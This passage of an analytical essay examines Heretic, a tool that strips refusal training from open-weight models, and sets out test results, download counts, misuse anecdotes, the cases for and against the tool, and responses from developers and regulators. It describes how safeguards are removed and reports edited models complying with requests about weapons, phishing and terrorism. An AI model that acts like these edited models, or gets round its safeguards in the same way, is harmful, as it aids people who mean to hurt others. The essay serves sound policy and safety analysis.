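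There is less evidence on how well data-level measures resist abliteration than on the other defences. Young cites one study of a 1.7B model in which the most complete recipe for building safety into the initial training was also the most robust. Neither Muhamed and colleagues nor Brugere and colleagues included a model trained on filtered data. Russinovich suggests combining filtering with a defence that acts after refusal removal. The two would at least protect against different failures, but the combination still needs testing.

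## What changes when removing refusals needs no expertise?

Most of these defences are still experimental. A typical open-weight model has only ordinary refusal training, and since Heretic appeared in November 2025, people have been able to remove it without understanding how the removal works. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic under the name p-e-w and died in November 2026, believed this gave users control they ought to have. Many security specialists worry that it also gives that control to people who want to hurt others.

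### Tests on edited models

In *One Pass to Break Them All*, Orr (2026) ran Heretic on five open-weight models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Orr works for Alice, a company that tests AI systems for their developers. Each model received 110 direct requests for help with weapons, malware, phishing, violent extremism or the sexual exploitation of children. A judge model labelled the answers, and people checked the labels. Partial answers counted as refusals. The original models complied with 5.8 per cent of the requests, and the edited ones with 98.0 per cent.

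Orr also tested a sixth model, which its makers had already retrained to drop its safety restrictions. The model still refused 43 per cent of the requests, but after Heretic's automated edit it complied with 97 per cent.

The edited Llama-3.1-8B refused 4 of Orr's 110 requests and the edited Qwen3-8B refused 1, far fewer than the phrase counts for the same models in Young's 2025 comparison. Orr counted an answer as compliance if it opened with a warning and then helped, which probably explains some of the difference. The two studies also used different prompts and may have used different versions of the tool.

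In May 2026 the *Financial Times* published tests it had done with Alice. The newspaper used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to a reprint in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The edited model answered questions that the original had refused. An edited version of Google's Gemma 3 answered requests about weapons, financial theft and child sexual abuse.

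These tests show that the edit is easy, but the story gives no refusal rates or scores for the models' other abilities, so the quality of the result is hard to judge. Ten minutes is also surprisingly short for Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. Weidmann reported about 45 minutes for a model with 8 billion. The newspaper may have run only a few trials, which would probably have given a worse edit than a full search.

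Google replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its open models go through rigorous internal safety evaluations before launch. It didn't say whether those evaluations include copies with the refusals removed. If they don't, they can't show what an edited copy would do. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it doesn't release models it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk.

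Alice didn't notify Meta, Google or GitHub, the site that hosts Heretic's code, before sharing its findings. Security researchers usually notify companies first so that the companies can fix a flaw before the public learns of it. Advance notice would have achieved less here because neither Meta nor Google can fix a model that people have already downloaded.

### Making an edited model and downloading one

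Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that removing a model's refusals used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. He was right that it no longer takes expertise, but he exaggerated a little. Hobbyists were already abliterating models in 2024, and a $400 laptop can run only small models.

Downloading an edited model is even easier. The user doesn't need Heretic, only a program that runs models, and many such programs work like any other desktop application. One person can make an edited model that thousands of others use.

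Even if a defence stops 99 of every 100 people who try to remove it, the remaining one can upload the modified model for everybody else. Weidmann told the *Financial Times* that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. For a popular model, the public may therefore be able to download a version without safeguards as soon as the fastest editor has made one.

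Experts would probably have edited the most popular models anyway. Heretic seems to make a bigger difference for obscure models that no expert has edited, and for people who want to make their own edited copy without leaving a trace of downloading one.

Several people have tried to measure how widely abliterated models have spread. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, gives the number on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Weidmann has published totals for models made with Heretic, and HeadTopics (2026) repeats his most recent figure from the German publisher heise.

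| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 models | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | WXXI News |
| March 2026 | Over 4,800 models, over 3.5 million downloads | Models tagged "abliterated" on Hugging Face | Orr |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 models | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | WXXI News |
| May 2026 | Over 3,500 models, 13 million downloads | Heretic models | Weidmann, in The Irish Times |
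| November 2026 | Over 100 million downloads | Heretic models on Hugging Face | Weidmann, in HeadTopics |

The number of edited models has clearly grown about tenfold since 2024, but the download figures are much less certain. Weidmann's May figure of 13 million downloads for Heretic models, which come from only one of several tools, is nearly four times Orr's March total for all tagged models. Two months of growth could explain part of the gap, and some Heretic models may not carry the "abliterated" tag. Nobody seems to have checked Weidmann's figure independently.

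None of these numbers is a count of people. One person can download the same model many times, and automated systems download models too. The model counts include many near-duplicates. Orr found that one account had uploaded 187 compressed copies, and that one edited model accounted for 398,000 downloads, about 11 per cent of the total.

### Willing models and capable models

Abliteration adds no knowledge to a model. If the original can't write working malware, the edited copy normally can't either, even if it no longer refuses. In the security experiment by David and Gervais, the edit made a model far more compliant but hardly better at the tasks, so refusals had evidently blocked few of the tasks it could solve. Young also cites a study in which edited coding models complied with requests to plant vulnerabilities in software, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

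*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The larger models were more likely to answer correctly. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from doing laboratory work, but the result suggests that removing refusals from a large model exposes more dangerous knowledge than removing them from a small one.

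Orr's 98 per cent therefore measures the model's willingness to answer more than the danger of its answers. Orr warns that the study didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct or usable. Each answer also stopped at 512 tokens, a few hundred words.

For some kinds of harm, a model that is willing to help may be most of what a criminal needs. A scam message doesn't require rare knowledge, and a small model can write fluent text. All the edited models in Orr's test complied with every phishing request, and the judge counted an answer as compliance only if it contained a usable web page. Abliteration probably matters more for these harms than for biological weapons, where a person also needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

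Encouraging violence takes even less ability. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that some edited models respond enthusiastically to plans for violence. He worries about the effect on people with few other social contacts. Neither a refusal count nor a test of technical skill would measure that danger.

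### What people could get without the edit

The harm that abliteration adds also depends on what people can already get from a search engine or an unedited model. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a benchmark that addresses both comparisons. Researchers at Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley runs, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models had been edited to remove their safeguards. One complied with 89 per cent of the requests and the other with all of them.

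Each request came in several versions. The models complied 17 per cent of the time when the user stated a wish to cause harm and 42 per cent when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same. These averages include the two edited models. If every model received the same prompts, and the edited ones complied about 95 per cent of the time with either version, the other 25 models complied with roughly 11 per cent of the openly harmful requests and 38 per cent of the requests from supposed researchers.

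A person who tells a simple lie can therefore get an ordinary model to comply fairly often. Abliteration raises compliance further, to 89 per cent or more, and makes the lie unnecessary. Orr's comparison starts at 5.8 per cent, so it overstates what the edit adds for someone willing to rephrase a request. Hadley's test allowed only one attempt per prompt, so a persistent user could presumably get an ordinary model to comply more than 38 per cent of the time.

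Tech Against Terrorism ran web searches for the same requests, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded the difference between that material and the models' answers. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. Nine of them gave accurate, usable instructions.

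This is evidence against the common objection that a model only repeats what is already online. But at least 13 of the 15 models still had their safeguards, so much of the danger Hadley describes exists without abliteration. One such answer is also a low bar, and the result doesn't show how often a model would help someone through every step of a real plan.

Hadley's second reply to the objection is that someone drifting towards violence may never need a decisive piece of information, and that a model can help by answering small questions and treating the plan as reasonable over many conversations. That is plausible, but the benchmark didn't test it because it used single questions and answers.

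### Evidence of misuse

Reports of people misusing edited models are still mostly anecdotes. According to WXXI News, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to plan an attack, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone seeking help with scam calls. Several people on X said they had made pornography with edited models. None of these examples shows that an edited model helped someone carry out an attack.

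Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which an AI system gave practical help, and links them to more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't say how many of the cases involved an edited model. Chatbots with their safeguards in place have also helped people plan mass violence.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. A company that runs a chatbot can see what people ask and close their accounts, but neither the developer nor the police can see what people ask an edited model on a home computer unless someone seizes the machine. Prosecutions also come months or years after the conduct, and Heretic was only a year old in November 2026.

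Hadley also discusses Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, who argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They point out that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple and familiar technology. Hadley accepts most of this but thinks it undermines their conclusion, because an edited open-weight model on private hardware is now cheap and simple too.

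That reply works better for small models than for the frontier models Hadley has in mind. He also writes that an individual can't run the largest open-weight models, such as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, at home. A terrorist who wants something cheap and private has to accept a weaker model, at least for now. Someone else could edit a large model and rent out access to it, but that operator could watch the users or cut them off.

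### How long closed models stay ahead

Abliteration needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT. People have found other ways past their safeguards. For example, Hadley cites a 2023 study in which researchers used a company's paid fine-tuning service and ten harmful examples to remove the safety training from a commercial model. But the company could respond by changing the service.

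The most dangerous abilities usually appear in closed models first. The Irish Times reports that open models have historically caught up within six to twelve months, and the International AI Safety Report, an expert review the British government commissioned, also puts the gap at less than a year. In April 2026 Anthropic said its closed Claude Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. If the usual lag holds, an open-weight model could do the same by the spring of 2027, and somebody would probably remove its refusals soon after release.

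The gap was still large in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits, so abliteration may have had few refusals left to remove in that area. Its developer published the weights four days after the test results.

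A lag of several months gives defenders such as software companies time to use the best closed model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers have an open model of similar ability. This works only if the companies use the time and their customers install the repairs. The lag helps much less against fraud or harassment, where current open models are already good enough for attackers.

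### Arguments about control

Weidmann compared AI models to search engines. He told NPR that criminals misuse them because they are tools, and that it is wrong for "this very small set of entities" to decide what is acceptable. He also warned that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, they would keep their power forever. In his last message about the project, he argued that people will come to see the world through AI, so control over one's own model will become a matter of freedom of thought.

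The argument about acceptable speech has some force. Models do refuse harmless requests, and abliteration usually reduces these refusals. A writer working on a violent novel, or a doctor asking about overdoses, can reasonably object to a company's blanket caution. But the edit doesn't separate this caution from refusals to help with murder, so a person who wants to remove only the caution usually removes many of those refusals too.

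The comparison with a search engine is weaker. A search company can remove results and answer a court order, but no company has that control over a model on a private computer. A search engine also doesn't normally write new instructions for a particular user or discuss their plan with them for weeks.

Weidmann's argument about power is hard to reconcile with the reassurance that edited models are too weak to be dangerous. If the models are good enough to balance the power of governments and large companies, they are good enough to help at least some criminals. A defender of Heretic could still say that the benefits are larger or more widely shared than the harms, but would have to accept that the harms exist.

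Researchers have more specific reasons to want models that don't refuse. Young says that refusals obstruct cognitive modelling, adversarial testing and security analysis. Schwartz, who warned that "the genie is out of the bottle", also thinks such models can help to catch criminals, and Hunter says that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. In the studies of defences described in the previous section, two groups used Heretic to find out which defences fail.

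These uses need access to edited models, but they don't all need a public tool that works for beginners. A police laboratory or university could hire someone with the skills. The public tool matters more to independent researchers and small organisations, who would otherwise depend on a large company's permission.

Hadley also thinks open-weight models are valuable for their cost and privacy, and because they let countries without a leading laboratory run capable systems under their own laws. He objects to developers publishing them with safeguards that a determined person can remove in a weekend. Hadley and Schwartz have a professional interest in this view, since Hadley runs the benchmark that he wants developers to adopt in some form, and Schwartz's company sells safety testing. Weidmann had an interest in defending his own software.

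### What hosts and developers have done

GitHub told the *Financial Times* that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows source code that someone could use to develop malware, on the grounds that such code has educational value and helps the security community. Under that policy, Heretic could stay on GitHub.

Hugging Face can limit access to models that people have trained specifically for harmful purposes, according to the International AI Safety Report. It's unclear how this would apply to abliterated models, because abliteration involves no training and the makers of general-purpose edited models can say, often truthfully, that their models have no harmful purpose. The site listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026. Hugging Face is at least involved in research on the problem, since one of its researchers co-wrote Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026),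 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, with academics and staff of the UK AI Security Institute.

Removing edited models from sites such as Hugging Face would make them harder to find, which might deter casual users. It would also push more people towards making their own, which Heretic has made easy. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available if such sites took the models down.

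According to a Reddit post that appears in Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, the Heretic project received a legal notice in May 2026 from a company representing Meta and deleted all its edited versions of Llama. If the post is accurate, the notice led the project to remove the models from its own pages, but it couldn't remove copies on other people's computers.

OpenAI tried to reduce the danger before release by leaving some hazardous material out of the training data for its open-weight GPT-OSS models. Kawin Ethayarajh, who studies AI at the University of Chicago, told the *Financial Times* that a model trained this way could be "naive" and fail to notice when someone is using it maliciously. He also doubted that leaving out harmful data would by itself make a model well behaved. The naivety he describes is a drawback in a model that still refuses requests,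 but it matters less after abliteration, because the edited model will usually comply whether or not it notices.

Hadley wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before they release a model, and to publish the results. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is very capable, he thinks the developer should restrict or cancel the release. He knows of no major open-weight release with such a test. OpenAI came close in 2025, when it retrained its GPT-OSS models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and published the results, but it used fine-tuning, not abliteration. Hadley would also require hosting companies to check customers who run edited models on a large scale.

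### What governments have done

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched NCITE demonstrate abliterated models. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that he was frightened by how easy it was to get such software on "kind of the black market". The models are actually on the same public sites as the originals, which is more awkward for lawmakers than a black market would be.

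An executive order of 2 June 2026 required US agencies to set up a review of AI models before release and to develop classified tests of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with major laboratories to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. These tests could show how much a model knows before anyone edits it. But the review is voluntary, and Hadley sees no plan to test systematically how models respond to would-be terrorists.

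The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the developers of the most capable ones, who must test for serious risks and reduce them even if they publish the weights. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that. Other laws, including those against fraud and child sexual abuse material, can still apply to what people do with an edited model.

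These rules mostly apply to the developer, before release. After release, there is no single company that a government can order to withdraw the model, as it can with a closed one.

### The archived project

Weidmann released Heretic 2.0 in early November 2026, adding options for reducing repetitive and flattering answers. On 28 November he archived the project's GitHub repository and stopped working on it, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber (2026) reported. He named no successor and suggested that users decide among themselves how to continue. By then the project had more than 43,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, up from 17,800 in March.

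Archiving makes a repository read-only, but people can still read and copy the code. In March, Orr counted 1,781 forks, which are copies that other users keep in their own accounts and can change. The refusal-direction method is also described in published papers, and Optuna, the search library, is a separate project with many other uses.

Without a maintainer, the original Heretic will gradually stop working on new models, because its code has to specify which matrices to edit and developers change how they build models. Someone will have to update one of the copies, and only that person will need the expertise that Heretic's users can do without.
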